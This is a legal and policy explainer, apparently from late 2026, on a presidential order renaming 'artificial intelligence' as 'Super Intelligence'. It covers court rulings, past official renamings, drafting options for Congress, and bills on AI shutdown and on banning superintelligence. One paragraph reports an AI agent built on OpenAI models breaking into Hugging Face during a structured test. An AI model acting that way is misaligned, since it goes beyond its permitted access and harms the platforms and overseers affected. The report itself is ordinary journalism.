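The court's remedy was narrower than its reasoning. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) set aside both memoranda and ordered the agencies to restore the pages on a list that the plaintiffs would draw up to their versions at the start of 29 January. The list came to 222 sites. The order did not cover pages that agencies had changed for other reasons, and in September the *Defendants Status Report* (2025) excluded three more on that ground. Bates refused to forbid a new removal policy because the government could still write a lawful one. Eight days after the ruling, OPM replaced the first memorandum with *Updated Guidance Regarding Executive Order 14168* (Ezell, 2025), citing its statutory powers over its own functions and the civil service.

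The government let the time for an appeal run out, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning. Another trial judge may find it persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. The agencies filed their final compliance report on 12 December 2025.

The plaintiffs' win in Doctors for America would be hard to repeat against the naming order. In that case, OPM had tried to control other agencies' websites without statutory authority, whereas the naming order comes from the president and each agency applies it to its own pages. The health agencies had also removed information that doctors used. A page that uses "SI" instead of "AI" still contains the same information, though a search for the old term may miss it.

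The government won the part of the case most similar to a renaming. When the agencies restored the pages, they added disclaimers in which they described the content as "extremely inaccurate". Bates held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge the disclaimers because they had not shown that the disclaimers injured them. If doctors could not sue over a warning to patients not to trust a medical page, a software company would struggle to sue over a change of name.

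Private authors have a better claim. In *Schiff v. Office of Personnel Management*, two Harvard doctors sued after a federal patient-safety site removed articles they had written because of brief references to transgender and LGBTQ people. The site would have restored the articles if the doctors had deleted those words, but they declined. In May 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered the government to restore the articles, finding that it had probably violated the First Amendment by discriminating against private speakers on a site it had opened to them. Doctors for America cited the decision to Bates in its *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) as further support for the case against OPM's memorandum. An agency that edited "artificial intelligence" out of an outside researcher's signed article would take a similar risk. A judge might see less discrimination in that edit because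 "AI" doesn't express much of a viewpoint, though Trump has made using the term look more like one by calling people who say it the enemy.

### Five documents

The same order has different effects on different documents.

| Document | May the agency write "SI"? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | Yes | Names that a statute fixes |
| Form that a statute requires | Only if the statute leaves the wording open | The statute, and White House approval of the form |
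| New regulation | Yes, as a defined label | The scope of the statute behind it, and the rulemaking procedure |
| Existing contract | Not on the strength of the order | The contract's own terms |
| Report to Congress | Usually | The question Congress asked |

A press release is the government's own speech, and nobody's rights depend on it. Agencies would still do well to use the legal names of laws and offices, if only so that reporters can find them.

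Forms are harder, because people have to answer them. If Congress has prescribed the exact question, the agency must print it. If Congress has prescribed only the subject, the agency may choose the words, but a new term can change the answers. A small lender might say yes when asked whether it uses "artificial intelligence" to screen loan applications, because of its fraud filter, but honestly say no when asked about "Super Intelligence". The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to get OMB's approval for most forms that go to ten or more people, and to get it again before making a "substantive or material" change. A new term that changes people's answers looks substantive. Printing the old term and the legal definition beside the new name would mostly solve the problem, and would also protect the lender from an accusation of lying.

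An agency writing a new regulation can call the technology whatever it likes as long as it defines the term, but it can't use the label to enlarge its powers. If a statute lets an agency regulate AI under the 2019 defense definition, a rule about "SI" in the Title 15 sense may cover less than Congress intended, and a rule about "SI" in the everyday sense of very powerful systems would cover far less. The agency would also have to explain its choice if commenters objected, and a court might not accept the president's preference as enough reason for a rule that changed anyone's obligations.

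The naming order leaves existing contracts alone, and ordinary contract law would protect most suppliers if it didn't. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its agreements with savings banks after Congress changed the banking rules. Many federal contracts have a clause that lets the purchasing officer change the specifications within the contract's general scope, with the price adjusted to cover any extra work. An officer could perhaps use that clause to have a supplier print "SI" on a dashboard, but not to reinterpret a promise the supplier had already made about "AI".

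The executive branch writes its own reports to Congress, but Congress decides what they must include. When a statute calls for an account of spending on artificial intelligence, the agency can call the subject Super Intelligence on the cover, provided that the figures include everything the statute requires. Figures from different years may not be comparable if the definition changes. If the 2025 figure used the defense definition and the 2027 figure used the one in Title 15, spending could appear to fall because some projects no longer counted. Courts would probably never review the discrepancy, since few people have standing to sue over a report to Congress. Congressional committees can ask for the figures again, write the definition into the next law, or cut the budget of the office that sent them.

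### Who decides what "AI" means in a statute

The president's choice of name does not bind a court interpreting "artificial intelligence" in a statute, and since 2024 the executive's opinion about the meaning has also counted for less. For forty years, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright*, relying on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law".

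Under *Chevron*, an agency could have argued that "artificial intelligence" in a statute was ambiguous and that judges should accept its new reading, "highly capable systems," as reasonable. Now judges decide which reading is best, though agencies can still try to persuade them. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), courts give an agency's view as much weight as its reasoning deserves. Under *Loper Bright*, a view carries particular weight if the agency formed it around the time of enactment and has kept to it since.

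The naming order is weak on both counts. Trump signed it eight years after Congress passed the defense definition and nearly six years after the Title 15 one. Courts generally read a statute's words as people understood them when Congress passed it. In *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), the justices looked to usage in 1925 to decide that "contracts of employment" in a law of that year covered independent contractors. A name chosen in 2026 is almost no evidence of what Congress meant in 2018 or 2020. OMB's instructions for reading the defense definition would have a better chance, because two administrations have used them and they deal with actual systems.

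Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term, and a court then checks mainly that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned properly. Section 238(f) of the 2019 defense act looks like such a grant, but its deadline has long passed, and it is unclear whether a later secretary of defense could write a new definition under it. Any new definition could apply only inside the department, so it would not change the civilian agencies' inventories.

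## What happened when other official names were changed?

The naming order is one of several recent changes to official US names, and the earlier ones have already led to legislation, lawsuits and expenses. When a president changes a name without Congress, the old name normally stays in the statutes that use it. Congress can remove the old name, but only from the statutes it amends.

| New name | Who made the change | Where the old name survived |
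|---|---|---|
| Gulf of America (2025) | The president, through the Interior Department | Older statutes, and most usage outside the United States |
| Department of War (2025) | The president, as a secondary title | The statute that establishes the Department of Defense |
| New names for nine Army bases (2023) | The Defense Department, after Congress ordered it to act | The old names returned in 2025 |
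| Intellectual disability (2010) | Congress | Statutes that Congress did not amend, and some state laws |

### The Gulf and its official register

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the American side of the Gulf of Mexico to be renamed the Gulf of America. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Restoring Names That Honor American Greatness* (2025), told the interior secretary to rename the "U.S. Continental Shelf area" off Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and Florida, as far as the boundary with Mexico and Cuba. Trump quoted this instruction in the White House's *Gulf of America Day, 2025* (2025).

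The order relied on a 1947 statute that makes the secretary and the U.S. Board on Geographic Names jointly responsible for keeping place names uniform throughout the federal government. President Benjamin Harrison set up the first such board in 1890 because federal maps and reports used different names for the same places. The board normally judges proposals under its own policies. Those policies generally don't apply when Congress, a treaty or an executive order has set the name, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Actions*. The board then only issues the name for official use and updates the federal databases.

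Google takes the names of American places from the database. After the government edited it, Google Maps began showing "Gulf of America" to users in the United States in February 2025. Users in Mexico still saw the old name, and users elsewhere saw both. Google was following its own policy of using official sources, and Trump's order did not bind it.

No federal register lists the names of technologies, so a software company has no entry to copy. A register also fixes what a name refers to. The Gulf has coordinates, so a ship's captain will end up in the same water whichever name the chart uses. Only the Title 15 definition ties "Super Intelligence" to particular things, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a given program fits it.

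The order did not change the wording of laws passed by Congress. The Gulf of Mexico Energy Security Act of 2006, which gives coastal states a share of offshore oil revenue, kept its title. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 206 for a bill to write "Gulf of America" into federal law, but a bill cannot become law on the House's vote alone.

### The reporters who kept the old name

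The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose style guide many American newsrooms follow, decided in January 2025 to keep using "Gulf of Mexico" while acknowledging the new name, "Gulf of America", because many of its customers around the world would not have recognised the new name without an explanation. The same order had changed the name of Denali, the highest mountain in Alaska, back to Mount McKinley. The AP accepted that change because the mountain lies entirely within the United States.

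On 11 February White House officials told the AP that its reporters would lose access to the Oval Office, Air Force One and other small spaces until it adopted the new name. The AP sued three officials ten days later. *The Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025), a timeline by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supported the AP in court, covers the early rulings. Judge Trevor McFadden refused an emergency order in February but told the White House that the case law was "uniformly unhelpful" to it. On 8 April he ordered officials to restore access. He reasoned that if the government admits some journalists to a room, it cannot exclude others because of their viewpoints.

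The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, suspended most of that order on 6 June. In *Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025), two of the three judges thought the White House would probably win on the most restricted spaces. In their view, the president may choose whom to admit to the Oval Office or his aircraft, even on the basis of viewpoint. McFadden had treated the Oval Office as a space that officials had opened to the press, while those two judges treated it as the president's own workplace, which a few reporters enter by invitation.

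The AP kept its access to the East Room, which the White House usually opens to a larger group of reporters, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Lets White House Exclude Associated Press*. The full appeals court left this arrangement in place in July 2025. Another panel heard the main appeal on 24 November 2025, according to *The Associated Press v. Budowich*, a case page from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that filed briefs supporting the AP. The lawsuit was still going on in September 2026, and the appeals court's preliminary ruling still allowed the exclusion (Boone, 2026, *A White House press ban was lifted this week*).

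The White House fared worse when it tried to remove reporters from the grounds. In September 2026 Trump banned CNN, MS NOW and Politico over coverage he disliked, and officials revoked some of their journalists' passes. Judge Timothy Kelly ordered the White House to return the passes, because officials had probably denied the journalists fair notice and a chance to respond. On 13 October he also found that the ban was probably "unlawful viewpoint discrimination". Two weeks later the outlets complained that officials were still keeping them out of the press pool, the small rotating group that follows the president, according to ABC News' *CNN, MSNOW and Politico ask court to make Trump access order permanent* (2026).

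The naming order gives officials no authority over a newspaper that keeps writing "artificial intelligence", but the Gulf order gave them no authority over the press either, and the AP still lost its place. The two disputes suggest that, as long as the appeals court's preliminary ruling stands, the White House could probably keep the newspaper's reporter out of the Oval Office for using the term, but would have much more trouble taking away the reporter's pass.

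### The Department of War as a second title

On 5 September 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14347, which lets the Department of Defense use "Department of War" as a "secondary title". The department moved its website from defense.gov to war.gov the same day, according to The Republic, an Indiana newspaper. Secretary Pete Hegseth had employees take down the gold letters outside his office and put "Secretary of War" on the door.

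A War Department ran the Army from 1789 to 1947, when Congress put the armed services under a new National Military Establishment. Congress renamed that body the Department of Defense in 1949, and that name is now in section 111 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Costs of Using the Name “Department of War”* (2026), a letter to two Democratic senators, explains that the order did not change the legal name. In their request for the letter, which the Senate Budget Committee (2025) posted, the senators warned that a parallel, unofficial name risked confusion.

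The Department of War renaming is the closest precedent for the naming order. In both cases Trump put a new name on official communications without changing the statutes, and asked for proposals within 60 days on how to make the change permanent. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, noted in mid-January 2026 that Congress had received none of the recommendations for the Department of War, which were due on 4 November 2025. The Fiscal Times' *Trump’s ‘Department of War’ Rebranding Could Cost as Much as $125 Million* (2026) reported that lawmakers had shown no real interest in a formal renaming.

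The War order is milder than the naming order because it adds a secondary title and leaves the first one in use. An officer can still write "Department of Defense," the department's legal name, on a letter. The naming order tells agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence," including in new press releases.

The new titles raise the same question of how far down an organization a new name should apply. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers, became the Warfighting Acquisition University. The Congressional Budget Office doubted that the Defense Health Agency would be a candidate for a similar change, since it spends much of its money on health care for military families. Under the naming order, unlike the War order, an agency can't make an exception because the word doesn't suit its work.

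Renaming the Pentagon is simpler than renaming AI in one respect, because a department is a single legal entity and it is clear which one is being renamed. If Congress made the new title official, it could copy the continuity clause from the 1949 change, so that contracts stayed valid without amendment. AI is a category with disputed boundaries, so Congress would have to say which version of the category it was renaming.

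### What a new name costs

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the order on the Department of War name would cost about $10 million if the change stayed mostly within the secretary's own office. A minimal change would cost a few million dollars, and a fast, department-wide one up to $125 million. Changing the name by law could cost hundreds of millions if officials replaced everything at once, though a gradual change might cost no more than the unofficial one.

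The department declined to describe its plans, so the Congressional Budget Office based its estimate largely on the Army's experience renaming nine bases that had honored Confederate officers. A commission estimated in 2022 that renaming them would cost $21 million. By March 2023 the Army expected to spend at least $39 million. The budget office converted that to a rounded-up figure of $550,000 for each organisation on a base, then multiplied it by the 18 directorates in the secretary's office to get about $10 million.

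For the upper figure, it took the commission's $62.5 million estimate for removing Confederate names and images throughout the department, raised it in the same proportion as the Army's overrun, and rounded up again. An alternative calculation, based on the number of employees, gave only $840,000 for the secretary's office. A partial report showed that the department had already spent $1.9 million, more than twice that amount, in 30 days on flags, plaques, badges and training materials. Because the results differ so much, the $10 million is best read as a rough midpoint.

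Some name changes have cost little. In 2004 the General Accounting Office became the Government Accountability Office. It kept its initials and used up its old letterhead, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) could find no estimate of significant costs. In 2013 CBO expected a proposed change to the Department of the Navy's title to cost less than $500,000, because few signs and flags used the department's full name.

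Renaming AI probably resembles these cheaper cases, because very little federal property is marked "AI", whereas Army bases have gates and road signs. Most of the expense would be staff time for editing web pages, templates and training courses, which the Congressional Budget Office counts as a cost because employees would otherwise have done other work. Its estimates depend most on how quickly agencies make the change. An agency that switches to "SI" when it next revises a document will spend little, while one that had to rewrite every old document under the "ban" Trump announced in October would spend far more.

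Some of the cost of renaming falls on other governments. North Carolina paid nearly $200,000 to change its highway signs when Fort Bragg became Fort Liberty, and about the same amount again when the name changed back.

### How Rosa's Law changed a word and nothing else

In 2010 Congress replaced the term "mental retardation" in a group of federal health, education and labor laws. The act is called Rosa's Law after Rosa Marcellino, a Maryland girl with Down syndrome whose family had objected to the label in her school records. Maryland changed its own statutes first, and Senator Barbara Mikulski then proposed the change in Congress. President Obama signed the federal law on 5 October 2010.

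Drafting it took some care, because courts tend to assume that Congress changes words for a reason. In *Stone v. INS* (1995), the Supreme Court presumed that an amendment is meant to have "real and substantial effect". If Congress had merely swapped the terms, parents of a child with severe dyslexia might have argued that "intellectual disability" was broader than the old phrase and now covered their child. A state trying to save money might have argued that it was narrower. Congress dealt with both possibilities in four steps:

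1. It listed the provisions it was amending, including parts of the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, the Rehabilitation Act and the Public Health Service Act, and gave the replacement wording for each.
2. It provided that, in those provisions, an intellectual disability means "a condition previously referred to as" mental retardation, with the same meaning for programs and for who qualifies for them.
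3. It told readers of existing regulations under those provisions to treat the old term as the new one until the agency amended them. An agency that did amend its regulations had to state clearly what the condition used to be called.
4. It disclaimed any intent to "change the coverage, eligibility, rights, responsibilities, or definitions" in the amended provisions, or to make states change the wording of their own laws.

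The second step matters most because it gives the new term the old term's meaning in each provision. If "mental retardation" had meant different things in two of the amended laws, the new term would have kept the old meaning in each. The naming order also defines its new term by reference to an old one, but it uses only one of Congress's two main definitions of AI.

The third step covers the years when old and new documents coexist. A benefits officer with an unamended regulation knew that the old and new terms meant the same condition. The naming order does not change older documents, so an official with a 2025 memorandum on "AI" and a 2027 one on "SI" has to compare their definitions to find out whether they cover the same systems.

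The change made by Rosa's Law was also easier to adopt. Specialists were already moving to "intellectual disability", and the main American professional association in the field had added the term to its name in 2007. Unlike "superintelligence", the phrase had no competing technical meaning. The term Congress removed had become an insult, and people who disliked the change had little reason to keep using it in public.

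The courts readily accepted the new term. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), a death penalty case, the Supreme Court cited Rosa's Law and said it would now use "intellectual disability" for the "identical phenomenon" that its earlier opinions had called "mental retardation".

### An agency follows on its own

Congress left the Social Security Act off its list, so the Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, did not have to change anything. It proposed the new term for its own regulations in January 2013, took public comments, and published a final rule that August. The rule took effect on 3 September, almost three years after Rosa's Law.

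The main change was to the agency's Listing of Impairments, which describes conditions severe enough to qualify an adult for benefits without further inquiry into what work the person can do, so a change in the term's meaning could have cost someone an income. The agency said that the new term would not affect how it evaluated claims, and it left the medical criteria alone. In 2016, a separate rule revised those criteria and changed the heading again, to "intellectual disorder". This third term is probably the clearest for the program, because "disability" already has a legal meaning there, as the test for receiving benefits.

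This is a helpful model for an agency that wants to put "SI" into a regulation. The Social Security Administration needed no new statute because it was changing its own words and keeping the substance. It still asked for comments, which shows that asking is practical, though not that the law required it. By keeping the new name separate from the new criteria, it also let applicants object to either one.

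In 2012, the agency that runs Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, replaced the phrase "intermediate care facility for the mentally retarded" in its regulations. The Medicaid statute kept the old phrase long after that. Facilities continued to operate under the new name, and the mismatch did little harm because both names referred to the same licensed institutions.

### How long the new names lasted

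Names that presidents and their appointees choose can change quickly when a new administration takes office. Alaska asked in 1975 for Mount McKinley to be renamed Denali, the name Alaska Natives had long used. Members of Congress from Ohio, President William McKinley's home state, held up the request for decades by introducing bills to keep the old name, because the Board on Geographic Names does not decide a question that is before Congress. In 2015 Obama's interior secretary, Sally Jewell, used her own power under the 1947 statute to rename the mountain. Trump's order of January 2025 reversed the change less than ten years later.

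The park around Mount McKinley is still named Denali National Park and Preserve. Congress gave it that name in 1980, and Trump's order renaming the mountain expressly kept it.

The 2021 defense act, which also contains the Title 15 definition of AI, ordered the Defense Department to remove names that commemorated the Confederacy. The Army renamed nine bases in 2023, but two years later the Trump administration restored the old names by finding other soldiers with the same surnames. Fort Bragg now honors Roland Bragg, a private who fought in the Second World War, instead of the Confederate general Braxton Bragg. The act restricted whom the names honored, so officials were free to bring back the same names for different people.

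## Could Congress make "Super Intelligence" the legal term?

Congress could adopt the name with an ordinary bill. Rosa's Law shows that it can change a term throughout a group of statutes without changing whom they cover. Deciding what the new term should mean is harder, and the naming order assigned the first attempt at a definition to Michael Kratsios.

### What Kratsios had to submit

Kratsios's draft definition of SI was due on 28 November 2026. Two accounts differ on how the draft had to deal with existing law. Dickey refers to possible changes wherever statutes mention AI, which would put a new word into many laws. Wiley refers to potential changes in the statutory definition of AI, which would alter what those laws cover. According to Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, Kratsios also had to assess whether a new definition should modify, expand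 or supersede the one in Title 15. If Mills is right, Kratsios could propose anything from a new label to a new legal category.

A search on 6 December 2026 found no published proposal. Kratsios may still have met his deadline, because the order set a date for submitting the language but none for publishing it. A delay would not be unusual, since Congress was still waiting for the recommendations on the Department of War's name ten weeks after they were due.

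There is little indication of what he will propose. Wiley expects him to build on his September speech to the UN Security Council, in which he talked about economic growth, scientific discovery, model testing and cybersecurity. Those policy aims don't indicate where he would draw the line between a Super Intelligence and other software. Neither does the order's policy statement, which Hendrix quotes in full. It refers to the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", which a court could not measure.

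A drafter has three main choices.

| Draft | What happens to the term "artificial intelligence" | Laws to edit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the name and keep the Title 15 definition | It leaves Title 15 and survives in other laws | The 2020 act and the laws that cite its definition | A careless general clause changes the scope of other laws |
| Define SI as the most capable systems | It stays | Almost none | Agencies and statutes use "SI" for different things |
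| Replace every definition of AI with one of SI | It disappears | All the AI laws | Every duty and program changes scope at once |

### Swapping the name

The simplest bill would amend the 2020 act to make "Super Intelligence" the term defined in Title 15. Even this would take more than one edit, because the definition's second sentence starts with "Artificial intelligence systems" and the same list of definitions defines machine learning as an application of artificial intelligence.

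The drafter would then have to go through the rest of the act. According to an editorial note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, the act created that chapter and a separate section on the standards agency NIST, and amended two sections of Title 42. The legal names of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative and its office also contain the old term. Wiley adds the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws that authorize AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department.

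The drafter could miss a cross-reference in the CHIPS and Science Act. The Act's research provisions give "artificial intelligence" the meaning that section 9401 of Title 15 gives "such term". If the bill renamed the term in section 9401, that section would no longer define "artificial intelligence". A court could probably presume, as *Jam* allows, that the Act had copied the 2020 text, and the research programs would continue under the 2020 definition and the old name. But Congress could avoid the argument by adding one line to the bill for the Act and another for the 2025 budget law, which borrows the same definition.

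A single clause providing that "artificial intelligence" in any federal law now means Super Intelligence would be easier to draft, but it would unintentionally change what some laws cover. Agencies' inventories of their AI uses would switch from the 2019 defense definition to the Title 15 one, which would shorten some agencies' lists. The limit on the nuclear weapons agency's AI spending, which doesn't define AI, would gain a definition and probably no longer cover hand-written physics simulations.

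The drafter could limit the clause to laws that use the Title 15 definition. Existing duties and funding would not change, but the U.S. Code would have two names for overlapping categories of technology, with SI in the laws about research and AI in the laws about how the government uses the technology.

Congress could also keep "artificial intelligence" in the statutes and add one sentence to the Dictionary Act, providing that "Super Intelligence", in any law or official document, has whatever meaning the governing statute gives to "artificial intelligence". Rosa's Law worked in much the same way. This approach would need no conforming amendments and would end the mismatch between the naming order and the inventories. It is probably the safest draft, but it would disappoint a president who wants the old term removed.

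### A new category for the most capable systems

If Congress left the legal definition of AI unchanged and defined SI as a narrower class within it, the legal term would come much closer to what "super intelligence" suggests. It would also fit the order's reasons, which concern frontier systems. The six technology executives who appeared beside Trump's signature have already accepted something similar. Mills reports that on 29 September they signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", whose commitments to internal controls, outside assessments and board oversight apply only to their frontier models.

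This draft needs hardly any conforming amendments, because no earlier statute uses the new term. Existing duties and programs would continue unchanged. The difficulty is setting the threshold, and a bill already before the House shows how easily a threshold can fail to identify the intended systems.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the act would cover a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing, at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers it to others earned at least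 $500 million from it in the previous year.

A model released last month has no revenue from the previous year, so the bill would not cover it, however capable it was. A model that a company kept for its own use would never meet the revenue requirement. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during a structured test with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing, so it might not cover that breach.

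Congress could base the threshold on what a system can do instead of what it costs or earns. Someone would then have to choose the tests, run them and revise them as models improve, and a company might not know whether its model qualifies until the tests are done. A threshold Congress wrote into the statute in 2027 could cover mid-range products by 2030.

The new category would also conflict with the naming order. NIH told grant applicants that it interprets "SI" using the Title 15 definition. Suppose Congress then defined SI as frontier systems and set aside $200 million for "Super Intelligence research". A university group training a small model to read heart scans would appear eligible under the NIH notice but would not qualify under the statute, which would control. Trump could resolve the conflict by amending his order to adopt the new definition, but agencies would then need another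 term, most likely "AI", for the systems it excluded.

### One definition for every law

The most ambitious bill would repeal both main definitions and write one definition of SI into all the laws that use either. This would create the single federal standard that Congress failed to create in 2020. The drafter would have to amend the 2020 act, section 238 of the 2019 defense act, the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2025 budget law, the AI in Government Act, the AI Training Act and the Advancing American AI Act, and then decide what to do about the laws that use "artificial intelligence" without defining it. Wiley's list of laws likely to need changes contains only research and standards laws, so a bill that followed it would leave the rules on agencies' own use of AI unchanged.

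The effect on the law would depend on the new definition. A broad one, such as the OECD's 2023 text, would have a fairly mild effect. Image generators and agents that set their own goals would fit the OECD text more easily than they fit the Title 15 definition. Some research projects would become eligible for funding, and agencies might have a few more systems to report.

A definition limited to the most capable systems would change far more. Most entries in the agencies' inventories would disappear, since models that score loan applications or sort mail are much less capable than that. The annual AI training for federal purchasing staff would cover only the most capable systems, although the staff mostly buy modest ones. OMB's safeguards for high-impact uses, including a rejected loan applicant's right to appeal, would lose much of their statutory basis. OMB could keep them on the president's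 own authority, but a later president could then drop them without asking Congress.

The bill would also need to protect programs already under way. The 2025 budget law pays for Energy Department models trained on scientific data, and some of those models may be quite small. Unless the bill exempted existing awards, a laboratory could find halfway through a project that its funding no longer covered the work.

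A new definition could change how much power states have to regulate AI. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including audits and incident reporting. If such a law used the new definition of SI, a broader definition would displace more state rules.

### Bills that already define superintelligence

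On 23 September 2026, the day after Trump announced his new name at the United Nations, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence", an older technical term. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term in two alternative ways. The first covers an AI system that equals or outdoes human thinking "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems capable enough "to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

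Under the bill, a person who tried to get around the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until that agency had rules in place, though Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI. The ban would extend to systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to help design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

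The bill's sponsors set a lower bar for "superintelligence" than specialists do. Roll Call explains that the word usually refers to AI that surpasses even "artificial general intelligence", which would equal human reasoning, but under the bill AI only has to match people. A prosecutor could already argue that the strongest models on sale match people across "a broad range" of tasks, since the bill's summary doesn't say how many tasks that means.

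Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had defined the same term a year earlier in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their definition is narrower because a system must meet all three of its conditions. It must work by itself for long periods toward broad goals, match or exceed people in most domains, and have the potential to change its own functions in ways that could escape human control. The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence, but it would not ban it.

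The table applies the three definitions to the same systems.

| System | SI under the naming order | Superintelligence under Sanders-Casar | Superintelligence under Hawley-Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained spam filter | Yes | No | No |
| Model that looks for broken bones in X-rays | Yes | No | No |
| Strongest chatbots on sale in 2026 | Very probably | Arguable | Doubtful, unless they can alter themselves |
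| Autonomous system that outperforms people at nearly everything and can rewrite itself | Yes, if it can pursue a goal that a person gave it | Yes | Yes |

A court would not confuse the government's SI with what Sanders and Casar want to ban, because their bill has its own definition and judges follow explicit definitions. If the two were treated as the same, the ban would also cover the first two rows. Running an email filter would be a crime, and NIST's draft "SI Risk Management Framework" would be guidance on managing an illegal product. The words are still easy to confuse in print. Roll Call's article on the bill reports that Trump would call AI "superintelligence", in one word, and three paragraphs later explains the same word in its technical sense.

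The similar names would cause a drafting problem if Congress passed both the ban and a law adopting the president's name. If that law simply replaced the term in Title 15, the ban would rely on a term that Title 15 no longer defined. If drafters updated the ban to match, it would define artificial superintelligence as "a Super Intelligence system" with certain abilities, which would be accurate but hard to read.

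A frontier category would fit the word best, but it would conflict with the ban more seriously. Both definitions would depend on exceptional capability, so the same model could easily meet both. One part of the Code might then fund the development of a system while another part made developing it a crime. Congress could prevent that by excluding anything the ban covers from the definition of SI, or by writing the ban as a list of forbidden capabilities with no name.

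### The politics of a renaming bill

The main disputes over AI in Congress in late 2026 concern who may shut down a dangerous system, who audits the developers, and whether federal rules should replace state rules, and have little to do with the name. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass his shutdown bill before the end of the session. Ten days later Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who introduced the FRONTIER Act with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, published a revised outline that would let states keep stricter laws. Both bills date from July, before the naming order, so the sponsors' use of "AI" was not a protest against it.

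A bill to make SI the legal term would have little time in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027, about five weeks after Kratsios's deadline. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses. From January, Democrats will have the majority in the House. On 18 November they elected Lieu chair of their caucus, which Broadband Breakfast describes as the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber. Democrats seem unlikely to vote for a name that Trump chose. Even a Republican House passed the Gulf of America bill by only five votes, and that bill has not become law.

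The name has a better chance inside a larger bill. One possibility is a bill that reauthorizes the National AI Initiative Act, which contains the Title 15 definition. In January 2026 the House Science Committee held a hearing on the administration's AI plan, with Kratsios as the witness, to prepare for legislation that would, among other things, reauthorize the act (House Science Committee, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, 2026). The annual defense authorization act is another possibility, since both main definitions of AI became law that way. A few lines on terminology would attract less attention there than in a bill of their own.

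Trump could also threaten to veto a bill that kept the old term. He vetoed the 2021 defense act, which contained the Title 15 definition, partly because it required new names for Army bases, and two-thirds of each house voted to override him.

Opponents of the renaming would also need enough votes in Congress to stop it. Congress could forbid agencies to spend money on the renaming, or require them to write "artificial intelligence" in their reports to Congress, and the *Zivotofsky* decision on passports would not give the president exclusive control over that wording. But Trump would have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. If a majority put the restriction into a bill that funded the government, Trump would have to sign it or risk a shutdown.

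## Do the states define AI the same way, and must they adopt the federal name?

Congress has passed no general law on how private companies may use AI, so most of the rules come from the states. California and Texas base their definitions of AI on the OECD's 2023 text, which differs from the Title 15 definition in several places. In 2026 Colorado replaced its AI statute with one on automated decisions that, according to the National Law Review, avoids the term "artificial intelligence." No state has to adopt the federal name, and California's governor has ordered his agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence."

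### How three states wrote their definitions

Until 2024, several California statutes mentioned AI but none defined it. In the 2023–2024 session, legislators introduced 63 bills and resolutions that mentioned AI, up from 13 in the previous session, and many had their own definitions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2885* (2024). One bill copied both sentences of the Title 15 definition almost word for word, and another described AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, proposed a single definition that other bills could cite and narrow.

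Her definition became law in September 2024. *California (2024) AB 2885 (Artificial Intelligence)* (2024), the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, shows that the definition applies only to its own section of the Government Code, but that the same act made laws on social media, an online community college and warehouse subsidies borrow it. But the California Legislature's *AB 316*, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, repeats the definition in full instead of citing it. The two texts match today, but an amendment to one would not change the other.

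Texas defines AI in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the act applies to every system that meets the definition, not only to high-risk ones.

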